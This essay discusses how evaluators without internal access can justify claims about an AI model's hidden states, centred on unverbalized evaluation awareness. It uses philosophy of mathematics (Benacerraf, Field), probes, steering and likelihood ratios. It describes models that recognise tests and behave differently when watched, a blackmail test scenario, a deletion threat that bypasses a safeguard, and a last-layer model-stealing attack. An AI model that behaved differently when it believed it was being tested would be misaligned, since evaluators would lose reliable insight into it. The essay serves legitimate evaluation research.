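# Verifying claims about an AI model's internal states without direct causal access

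## Internal states of a model and the kinds of access an evaluator can have

A claim about an AI model's internal states is about what happens inside the model as it processes an input, not what it writes. An example is the claim that a model represents its situation as a test but does not say so. This claim matters to safety evaluators because they run tests to learn how a model will behave in ordinary use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside one. Many evaluators work outside the company that built the model and lack direct causal access, meaning they can neither read the model's internals nor change them. The problem is what, if anything, could justify these evaluators in believing the claim.

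The example shows what researchers call evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines the unstated kind as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to write anything acknowledging it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a likely instance from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. In the test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers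 then passed the model's activations (its internal numbers) to an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. One description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar case, in which an early snapshot of the model handled a long simulated emotional-support conversation well while the verbalizer repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading.

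Counting a model's explicit statements is a poor substitute for examining its internal states. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who looked only at unprompted statements would have concluded that awareness was falling.

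### From text to activations to output

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Successive stages of computation, called layers, then update these vectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes one model, Gaperon, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces about 131 million numbers in the layers' outputs alone.

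These numbers are the model's activations, which it computes while processing a particular input. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it computes. Only the activations change from one conversation to the next, so the running example is a claim about activations. The weights give the model the ability to recognize tests, but whether it recognized this one depends on its activations during the test.

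Within each layer an attention step gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

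where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward step. After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, the weight matrix $W_U$ produces one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model, which returns only probabilities, from the system, which includes the software that picks tokens and any attached tools. An evaluator usually sees the output of a system.

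Suppose that while processing a suspiciously neat scenario, the model computes activations that carry the information "this is a test." That information can influence later text in two ways. The model may write down its suspicion, which then becomes part of its input. Or attention may retrieve the information directly from the earlier activations, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes for attention in general. In the second case, the suspicion can affect a decision hundreds of tokens later without appearing in the text.

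### Probes and steering in outline

Research on evaluation awareness repeatedly uses two techniques that work with a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains that probes are usually linear because a complicated function could compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the activations. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept they represent.

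Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes for evaluation awareness partly because asking a model about tests may itself make it suspect one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built an especially simple probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair opened with words like "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator." The researchers recorded the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, averaged the 16 differences, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction $\hat v$. A new prompt's score is the sum of the products of matching entries in its activation vector $a$ and $\hat v$. If vectors had only two entries, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation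 (2, 1) would give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A high score means the activation resembles those for real users, and a low score means it resembles those for evaluators.

The researchers steered the model by replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha m \hat v$ while it was running. $m$ is the typical length of an activation vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with negative values pushing toward "evaluator."

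They probed six openly available models. At its best layer, each probe separated benchmark prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order; guessing gives 0.5.) A second language model, acting as judge, found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark prompts. Across prompts, the probe's score correlated only weakly with the judge's, below 0.19 at every layer of every model. But steering raised the judge's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Unverbalized awareness would produce this pattern, but so might a direction that mostly follows some other difference between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. Distinguishing these explanations requires further controls, because a good AUROC is consistent with both.

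### Claims about numbers and claims about content

Anyone who has a model's weights and input can check the claim that the projection onto $\hat v$ is 2.0 at layer 20, at the last token, by recomputing it. Recomputing can't confirm that the vector stands for "I am being tested", because that is a claim about content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark on how odd it is that researchers can observe every number in a neural network exactly and alter any of them at will, which physicists can't do with the systems they study, and still not understand the network.

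*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends that AI researchers use two terms from philosophy for this distinction. The vehicle is the internal item that represents something, here a pattern of activations, and the content is what it represents. Evaluators can locate a vehicle and be wrong about its content. A vector that is large in tests and small elsewhere might represent "I am being tested," "this text has the format of an exam question," or "this story is made up." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they built an automated grader for their verbalizer's descriptions. The hard part was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the task's format or subject. Even the phrase from the blackmail case is somewhat ambiguous, since a constructed scenario need not be a safety test.

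What gives a vehicle its content is an open question. On a simple causal view, a state represents whatever triggers it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the standard problem with this view. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, the view cannot explain why the state misrepresents the horse as a dog rather than correctly representing dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Other theories appeal to the state's function in guiding successful behavior, or to the history of learning that gave it that function. The choice of theory affects how an evaluator interprets the running example. A vector might be large on safety tests and also on homework that real students paste in. The model could be misrepresenting the homework as a test or correctly representing both as exam-like text, and the activations would be the same in either case.

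In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use "internal state" for any measured condition of a system, whether or not it represents anything, which makes it a useful term when the content is in doubt. They distinguish a state that only carries information, meaning that it correlates with something, from one that the system uses. A representation in the stronger sense is an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses as standing for it. The programmer Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, illustrates the difference with a mind-reader who knows German and scans the brain of someone who does not. By combining the brain's responses to individual letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that appears whenever the person looks at a German verb, but the knowledge of German would be entirely the mind-reader's.

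Whether a situation is really a test is a separate question from whether the model represents it as one. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and that ordinary users sometimes send prompts designed to test a model's limits. An evaluator who knows where a prompt came from therefore does not necessarily know how the model represented it.

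### Four grades of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that developers give outside evaluators into none before release, black-box, grey-box and white-box. These levels are based on how deeply an evaluator can get into the model and the security risks that come with it. For claims about internal states, a slightly different division works better, based on causal routes, the chains of causes and effects that link an internal state to the evaluator's belief about it.

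| Grade | What the evaluator can do | Causal route from the state to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Neither query the model nor inspect it | None through the evaluator's own testing |
| Output access (black-box) | Send inputs and see outputs | State → later computation → output → evaluator |
| Read access | Also record activations without changing them | Adds: state → recording → evaluator |
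| Intervention access | Also change activations or weights and observe the effect | Adds: evaluator's change → state → output → evaluator |

The two schemes mostly match, but they differ on fine-tuning (further training on data the evaluator chooses). Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access when the evaluator supplies only the data. Under the causal division, it is a form of intervention because it changes the weights.

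An evaluator without direct access to a model's internal states can still have evidence about them. The developer may publish measurements, in which case the internal states affect the evaluator's evidence indirectly, through the developer. The evaluator may also know what data the model was trained on. Training is then a common cause, meaning that it produces both the internal state and the evidence for it, so the two match without either causing the other.

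An evaluator with output access has a causal connection to the model's internal states in both directions. If the model suspects that it is being tested, and this suspicion changes the probability of even one word, it can change what the evaluator reads. The evaluator can also influence the suspicion by rewriting a prompt to look more or less like a test, then watching how the answers change. Both links are indirect, since many other internal states affect the same words and rewriting a prompt changes much else besides the suspicion. "No direct causal access" therefore usually means that an evaluator cannot read internal states or intervene on them directly, even though some causal connection remains.

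Read access lets an evaluator record a model's internal states instead of relying on what the model writes. A recording can show that a pattern is present, but not that the model uses it. Intervention access lets the evaluator test whether it does. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels in code) more often in evaluations than in deployment. When they steered its activations toward deployment, the model behaved during evaluations as it would have in deployment.

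Even the highest grade of access does not turn a claim about the content of a model's internal states into a claim about numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked at the developer, recorded the model's activations and steered it, but they still describe its true belief about being tested as unobservable.

### Three cases with no causal route

A route of access can also be missing entirely. The clearest example is a model the evaluator cannot query, such as one a company has trained but not released.

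A state may also affect no output. Baker and colleagues allow for states that contain relevant information in an easily readable form but play no causal part in behavior. An evaluator with only output access cannot detect such a state, but one with read access can. The running example may not be such a case, because a state can affect behavior without being mentioned. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models with the same type-hint habit and resampled their main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still wrote type hints 7.0% more often in evaluation-like contexts, and after the same treatment a smaller model did so 65.3% more often. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a related result, in which steering increased test-specific behavior without a proportional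 increase in talk about tests.

The remaining case concerns facts about content, if content is not itself a cause. The next layer operates on a vector's numerical values, and it would compute the same result whatever the vector stood for. Philosophers have long discussed a parallel worry about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* covers how mental properties could be causally relevant to bodily behavior. The worry is greater under externalism, the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings. In the example from PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation*, a person thinks about water because there is water in that person's world, while a physically identical twin on a planet with a similar-seeming liquid does not. By analogy, two models with identical weights and activations might differ in content because they were trained differently, and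 neither reading nor intervening would reveal the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether externally fixed content can play a causal role, and an overview on PhilArchive lists Tyler Burge and Fred Dretske among those who hold that it can.

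## The argument that reliable belief needs a connection to the facts

Philosophers of mathematics have long studied a similar problem. As most people conceive of them, numbers have no location and cause nothing, yet mathematicians seem to know a great deal about them. In *Mathematical Truth*, Benacerraf (1973) asked how such knowledge is possible. Much of the debate that followed also applies to an evaluator who can neither read nor change a model's activations.

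### Benacerraf's problem about numbers

Benacerraf compared the claim that at least three large cities are older than New York with the claim that at least three perfect numbers are greater than 17. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The two sentences have the same grammar, so he wanted one account of truth for both, in which each is true if enough objects of the right kind stand in the right relation. He also wanted that account to allow people to know such truths, and he thought that knowing a claim requires some causal relation to the things it is about. In his example, Hermione knows that the black object she is holding is a truffle, and in the normal case, its being a truffle is part of what causes her to believe that it is one. Nobody can give a similar causal explanation for a belief about perfect numbers, so the account seems to allow people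 to know the claim about cities but not the claim about numbers.

He supported the causal view by looking at how people challenge claims to knowledge. When a claim is true and the person making it reasons well, but we still doubt that she knows it, we often argue that she could not have obtained the evidence because nothing in her history put her in contact with it. A critic might similarly challenge an evaluator by pointing out that the company never let her run the model. The causal view also has followers outside academic philosophy. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect," with whatever one wants to know about.

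Benacerraf cited Alvin Goldman, among others, who proposed a causal theory of knowledge in 1967. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, points out that Goldman meant the theory to cover only empirical claims, not mathematics. Goldman also did not require the fact to cause the belief, which would have ruled out knowledge of the future. If a friend says on Sunday that she will go into town on Monday, her plan causes both the listener's belief and the trip, and for Goldman a common cause of this kind is enough.

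Goldman also required the believer to have worked out the important links in the causal chain. Without this requirement, his account might seem to allow too much, since the Big Bang is presumably a common cause of almost every fact and every belief. The listener on Sunday meets the requirement because she understands how plans lead to trips. An evaluator who knows only that she and a model both learned from human writing has not worked out the important links.

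Clarke-Doane reports that almost all philosophers, including Goldman, have since rejected the causal theory for reasons unrelated to numbers. The theory does not easily account for general truths or for events far away in space and time. Evaluators could largely ignore the case against them if it depended on that theory.

### Field's version

In 1989 the philosopher Hartry Field published a version of the argument that does not need a theory of knowledge. Field grants that numbers exist, that mathematicians' beliefs about them are true, and that mathematicians have some reason to hold those beliefs. He asks how beliefs about such remote objects could match the facts so well. He concludes that if it appears impossible in principle to explain the match, that tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever reasons support them.

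Baras (2016), in *Our reliability is in principle explainable*, illustrates the demand for an explanation with coin flips. If someone flips a fair coin 100 times, the resulting sequence had a probability of only $2^{-100}$, but nobody finds it puzzling, because some sequence had to come up. If two fair coins land the same way on all 100 flips, which is equally improbable, everyone suspects a connection. Field's example is a couple, John and Judy, whom people keep seeing in the same cafés and cinemas. Explaining each of John's visits and each of Judy's separately would not remove the puzzle. Slightly better odds of a match would not remove it either. Baras calculates that if both coins landed heads about 58.7% of the time, a perfect match would be 20 times more likely but still extremely improbable.

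Topey (2020), in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, reduces Field's principle to a demand for coherence. People can't justifiably keep both a set of beliefs and a theory that makes it impossible in principle to explain why those beliefs are accurate. They don't need to have the explanation already. Topey does not remember how he came by his beliefs about the atmosphere of Venus, but he is confident that some causal explanation exists, so the principle does not undermine those beliefs. In the same way, people could trust their eyes long before anyone could explain vision. An evaluator does not need a finished theory of how a model's suspicion affects its words. She has a problem only if her own view of the situation makes such a theory impossible.

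### The argument applied to a model's internal states

Philosophers have extended Field's argument from mathematics to morality, logic and claims about what is possible. Benacerraf and Field were not writing about AI, but this section applies their argument to it. For example, an evaluator might judge, transcript by transcript, whether a model represented its situation as a test.

1. The evaluator holds that her judgments are mostly true.
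2. If they are, they match the model's internal states over many cases, and such a match needs an explanation.
3. Only four explanations are available: the states cause the judgments, the judgments cause the states, something else causes both, or a definition or a law of logic links them.
4. None of the four holds.
5. The match is therefore impossible to explain even in principle, and the judgments lose whatever justification they had.

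A model's internal states cause an evaluator's judgments when the model's representation of a test changes a word that she reads. Her judgments could cause the states if she had intervention access, decided that the model should represent a test, and steered it until it did. Training or the prompt can also cause both the states and the judgments. If "the model represents a test" simply meant that the model behaves in a certain way, the two would be linked by definition, because anyone who observed the behavior would have observed the fact.

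For most evaluators, at least one of the four holds. Activations, unlike numbers, have causes and effects, and even an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs has an indirect causal connection to the activations. Field's argument therefore does not show that her judgments are unjustified.

She still has to explain why her judgments match the model's states. A causal route from the states to her judgments doesn't explain this by itself, because a model's words may depend only a little on its suspicion and much more on the topic of the prompt. In that case, her judgments will mostly follow the topic.

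### What a missing explanation would show

Clarke-Doane complains that nobody has made clear what the missing explanation is supposed to show. He finds two reasonable candidates, that the beliefs are not *safe* (the believer could easily have had false ones) and that they are not *sensitive* (she would still have held them if they had been false). He then proposes Modal Security, the principle that information can undermine all of a person's beliefs of some kind only by giving her reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. Learning that a pill gave her random beliefs about some subject would give her such a reason, since she could easily have ended up with different ones.

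Mathematical beliefs pass both tests easily. If mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, there is no possible situation in which 2 + 3 is not 5 but people still believe it is, so sensitivity holds trivially. Safety then requires only that people could not easily have had different beliefs, and evolution may explain why they could not. So if Modal Security is correct, Field's challenge has little force against mathematical beliefs, its original target.

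Facts about a model's internal states, unlike mathematical facts, could easily have been different. A little more training or a reworded prompt might change them. Suppose an evaluator reads the blackmail scenario from the test of Claude Opus 4.6, finds the story contrived, and concludes that the model must have found it contrived too. She would still have believed this if the model had taken the story at face value, so her belief is not sensitive. If the model could easily have done so, her belief is not safe either. The argument therefore succeeds against her belief, even though it may fail against beliefs about mathematics.

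Baras reaches the same contrast by way of probability. He argues that a striking match calls for an explanation on which the match was highly probable. Let $A$ be the fact that a person holds a certain belief, $B$ the fact that makes it true, and $E$ the explanation of why she holds it. If $B$ is a necessary truth, its probability is 1, and

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid E) = P(A \mid E).$$

When a fact could not have been otherwise, whatever explains a person's belief in it also explains why the belief is true. This does not hold for facts that could have been otherwise, and Baras gives an example that should worry evaluators. An author believes, out of wishful thinking, that a yearly anthology will pick his article as one of the ten best, and it does. His temperament fully explains why he holds the belief, but not why it is true, since the editors could easily have overlooked him.

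Baras's reasoning also shows that the list of four explanations is incomplete. He imagines learning that one of the two matching coins has heads on both sides. The other coin may then land heads every time for some unrelated reason, such as a heavy bias, and the match is no longer puzzling. Something similar can happen with models. Suppose an evaluator says "it represents a test" about 95% of transcripts, whatever they contain. If the model represents a test in 60% of them, and her verdicts are independent of its states, she is right 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40). If the model represents a test in 99% of them, she is right 94% of the time, though no individual verdict depends on the model's state. But she can use this explanation only if she knows that the state hardly ever varies, and she needs one of the four links to know that.

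Topey argues that only false positives, situations in which a person wrongly believes something, can undermine the belief. If someone discovers that he is unduly skeptical about parakeets and could easily have denied that they exist, this gives him no reason to give up his belief in them. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose method misses most cases of evaluation awareness can still trust it when it finds one, provided that it rarely raises false alarms. But safety evaluators often want to claim that a model did *not* represent its situation as a test. The misses count fully against that claim, because each one is a false positive for it.

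However, sensitivity may be too strict a requirement. Topey discusses a juror who has seen abundant evidence of guilt and believes that no elaborate conspiracy framed the defendant. This belief seems reasonable, even though the juror would have seen the same evidence and believed the same thing if there had been such a conspiracy. Likewise, an evaluator might be justified in believing that a model is not hiding its suspicion too well for any test to reveal. She would need grounds for thinking such concealment unlikely, as the juror has grounds for thinking elaborate frame-ups rare.

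### How much a common cause can support

A common cause can justify a belief about a state that has no influence on the believer, but only up to a limit. Let $S$ be the claim that a model represents safety tests as tests, and let $C$ be the claim that its training data included many descriptions of such tests. The evaluator has some evidence $E$ about the training data, perhaps a published description. If $E$ bears on $S$ only through $C$, then

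$$P(S \mid E) = P(S \mid C)\,P(C \mid E) + P(S \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C \mid E).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of models trained on such descriptions represent tests as tests, compared with 20% of other models. An evaluator who gives $C$ a probability of 0.5 should give $S$ a probability of 0.55. If the published description raises her confidence in $C$ to 0.8, her probability for $S$ rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, even though the model has done nothing to influence her.

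Her confidence can't rise above 0.9, however much she learns about the training data, because one in ten models with that kind of data lacks the state and nothing she knows distinguishes it from the other nine. To meet Goldman's requirement that the believer work out the links, she also needs the figures of 90% and 20%, and somebody must have examined the states of some models to get them.

### The three strict cases

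The argument has more force in the three cases where a causal route may be missing altogether.

When an evaluator has never queried a sealed model, its states and her beliefs do not cause each other. But if she knows how the company trained it, or has studied a similar model, her beliefs and the model's states may have a common cause, in which case the premise that no link exists is false. Some claims about a sealed model are predictions, because the model has no activations for a given prompt until someone runs it on that prompt. An evaluator making such a claim is in the position of the listener who knows on Sunday about Monday's trip.

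She can know only general things in this way. She may justifiably believe that the model tends to represent contrived scenarios as tests. But if she knows nothing about a particular conversation inside the company last week, none of the four links is available, and a confident belief about whether the model did so then would be unjustified. The same is true of every claim about the model's learned representations if she knows nothing about its training or related models.

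*The Fabric of Real Things* discusses epiphenomenalism, the view that neurons produce consciousness but consciousness affects nothing in return. On this view, a universe without consciousness would look the same from outside. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can't tell whether the model has an internal "this is a test" state that doesn't affect those outputs.

The prompt, however, is a common cause of the state and of the evaluator's belief about it, since it helps produce the state and she knows what the prompt was. If researchers with read access have found that prompts of this kind nearly always produce the state in this model, she can infer the state from the prompt alone. The comparison with consciousness fails here, to her advantage, because recordings show activations even when they change no output. Without anyone's recordings, she has no reason to prefer one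 hypothesis to the other, and the argument succeeds. Even with them, her belief is not sensitive to exceptions, because she would still believe the state was present on the rare occasions when the prompt failed to produce it.

Evaluators can't easily avoid facts about content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that safety work requires knowing an AI system's goals and its beliefs about the world, which are matters of content. Even if content causes nothing, an evaluator might still learn about it through whatever determines it.

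Several theories would let her do this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how a causal theory could apply to language models: cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes the model's activations about cats. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) proposes that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, hold that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to settle whether it has beliefs or desires, and that interpretation has to rest on behavior. Because training text and behavior both have causes and effects, an evaluator could learn about them in the ordinary way and then use one of these theories to work out the content.

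Baras describes David Enoch's explanation of moral knowledge, which combines the same two kinds of step. On this account, natural selection gave people beliefs that favor survival, and survival is generally good, so their moral beliefs tend to be true. The step from selection to belief is causal, but the step from survival to goodness is non-causal, as is an evaluator's step from training history to content.

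The evaluator is most likely to go wrong at that step, because she needs to have chosen the right theory of content and the theories disagree about cases that matter to her. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that the causal pathway from a dog to the state it triggers runs through reflected light and an image on the retina, and that a causal theory has to explain why the state is about the dog and not the light. The pathway from a safety test to a model's activations runs through the wording of the prompt, so the state might be about the test or about the wording. Theories that tie content to history also disagree with theories that tie it to present organization about a system that has the right organization but no history.

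A theory of content, if true, is presumably true necessarily, as mathematics is, so the evaluator's belief in one faces Field's original challenge. Baras would reply by explaining why she could not easily have believed otherwise, but that is hard to maintain when experts disagree, and Baras himself worries that moral disagreement weakens his reply in the same way. Topey rejects the appeal to necessity altogether. His test is whether the believer would go wrong in situations that are possible as far as she can tell, and as far as an evaluator can tell, a rival theory of content is correct. No premise of the argument clearly fails here. She can reduce the problem by making claims on which the main theories agree, but when only one disputed theory supports the claim that a state means "I am being tested" rather than "this text looks like an exam", she has no good answer to Field.

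### Justified beliefs and reliable methods

A method is reliable if it produces mostly true beliefs. A belief is justified if the person who holds it is entitled to hold it. Some philosophers think justification depends entirely on reliability. According to Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman*, Goldman gave up the causal theory and came to hold that reliable processes of belief formation produce justified beliefs. On the simplest form of this view, an evaluator who uses a reliable method has justified beliefs even if she chose the method by tossing a coin and has never checked it.

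That account is of little use to evaluators, though it may be sound for ordinary perception. Two evaluators might use different methods and disagree about whether a model recognized a test. If one method is reliable, Goldman's view implies that the person using it is justified, but neither evaluator can tell which of them that is, and nor can anyone who has to act on their reports. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that because errors in computer systems can have serious moral and legal consequences, people who rely on a system's results must justify their readiness to believe them rather than assume they are correct.

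An evaluator therefore needs a reason to think her method reliable, though she does not have to answer every skeptic. Field allows people to use what they already know, and scientists explain the reliability of eyesight with theories they could not have developed without eyesight. An evaluator may likewise use what she already knows about how language models compute. But she can't count the method's own verdicts as evidence that they are right.

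Adding another reliable party to the chain also does not help by itself. Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, considers the suggestion that human mathematical beliefs are true because God designed human minds well. He replies that if mathematical facts are independent of God, someone must still explain why God's beliefs match them. Similarly, an evaluator who trusts a detection tool because its developer vouches for it must now explain the developer's accuracy instead of her own. The developer's word becomes a good reason to trust the tool when someone has compared the tool's verdicts with independently known states, for instance by measuring its hit rate on models with planted states.

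Such a reason can also lapse. Clarke-Doane imagines a machine that sorts logical formulas into valid and invalid. Independent checks have confirmed every verdict before the last five, all of which were "valid". A trusted source then reports that the machine was stuck during those five. Anyone who believed them because the machine produced them should now stop, even though they may well be true and the machine's earlier record was excellent. Similarly, a detector that worked on last year's model and returns "no awareness" for every transcript from this year's might be right each time or might be stuck, and the evaluator can't tell which from the detector's earlier record.

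## What a model's outputs can and cannot establish about its internals

A model's outputs are only indirectly connected to its internal states, and that causal connection may be too weak to support the claims an evaluator wants to make. An output supports a claim to the extent that the output is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

### The likelihood ratio

Let $H$ be the claim that a model represents safety tests as tests, and let $E$ be something it writes during one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true, divided by its probability if $H$ is false. Multiplying the evaluator's earlier odds by this ratio gives her new odds:

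$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

An output supports a claim about a model's internals only to the extent that the output is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If it is equally probable either way, it gives no reason to change one's confidence in the claim. When Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, the refusal was weak evidence that it suspected a test, because a well-trained model would probably also decline if it believed the story.

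Suppose a model mentions being tested in 3% of transcripts if $H$ is true and in 0.1% if $H$ is false. One transcript with a mention has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to 97%. One without a mention has a ratio of 0.97/0.999, or about 0.971, and lowers the probability from 50% only to 49.3%.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the lowest error rate that any method of judging can achieve. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the best rule is to choose whichever makes the output more probable, and this rule is wrong with probability

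$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any set of outputs. In the example the gap is 0.029, so an evaluator with one transcript would be wrong about 48.6% of the time. A mention would be strong evidence, but she would rarely see one.

More transcripts help if they are independent, because their ratios multiply. A hundred transcripts that don't mention a test would have a combined ratio of about 0.05, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 5%. But if training had discouraged the model from mentioning tests, it would not mention one in any of the hundred transcripts, whatever it suspected, and she would learn almost nothing from them. As in the training-data example, the figures of 3% and 0.1% would have to come from models whose states somebody has checked.

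### Networks that compute the same sum

Sometimes the ratio is exactly 1 for every output a model could give. For example, suppose two small networks both return the sum of two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The sum-and-difference network has two hidden units (numbers it computes between input and output), $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and reads out only the sum. The sum-only network has one hidden unit, $x_1 + x_2$.

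| Input | Hidden state, sum-and-difference network | Hidden state, sum-only network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The two networks give the same output for every pair of numbers, so no output test can tell them apart. A single recording of their hidden units would distinguish them, because only the sum-and-difference network represents the difference between its inputs.

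The difference $x_1 - x_2$ matters to an evaluator even if it does not affect the network's current output, because a small change could make the output depend on it. Adding the two hidden units and halving the result gives $x_1$, which for the input (3, 1) is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Retraining only the output weights could therefore make the sum-and-difference network return its first input exactly. The same retraining could not do this for the sum-only network, whose hidden state is the same for (3, 1) and (2, 2). A developer who trains a model further after a safety test could cause this kind of change.

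Networks with the same outputs can also differ in hidden states that they do use. A separate-inputs network might have the hidden units $x_1$ and $x_2$ and add them only at the output. It uses both units, and neither of them holds the sum. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the general case for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. If the matrix $W_1$ turns inputs into hidden states and $W_2$ turns hidden states into outputs, then any invertible matrix $Q$ gives another network with the same function:

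$$W_1' = Q W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 Q^{-1}$$

The two copies of $Q$ cancel when the layers are combined. Setting $Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ turns the separate-inputs network into the sum-and-difference network. The researchers proved that such networks can solve a task perfectly with almost arbitrary hidden states. For example, they chose weights that solved a classification task while the items' hidden states traced the shape of an elephant.

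An evaluator who knows how training shaped a model's weights may be able to rule out hidden states that its outputs leave open. Braun and colleagues proved that if a network solves its task with the smallest possible total of squared weights, its hidden states are fixed up to a rotation or reflection. In the example, the squared weights total 5 in the sum-and-difference network and 3 in the sum-only network. Deleting the idle unit always lowers this total, so a network that minimizes it never carries the difference. Robustness to errors in the weights also limits the hidden states, but robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not.

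### What the input-output function determines

Konda (2026) states in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* that an evaluator can infer a property of a network from its input-output function only if every setting of the weights that produces this function has the property. Carrying the difference does not meet this condition, so even unlimited queries could not establish whether a network does it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a practical example. If threatening a model with deletion bypasses a safeguard, the evaluator learns that the safeguard failed, but not why or which components were responsible.

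Researchers have recovered a good deal about networks' internals from outputs alone. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) showed that networks of a common type can often be reconstructed from their outputs, except for the order and scaling of their units. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained several oversized networks to imitate a target and looked for the weights that the imitators shared. This recovered the target's weights in a network whose layers were less than 10% larger than the target's.

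Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last weight matrix of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack works because a language model computes its tens of thousands of token scores from a much shorter hidden vector. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the scores therefore all lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as the hidden vector has numbers. An attacker with enough responses can find this subspace, and from it the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

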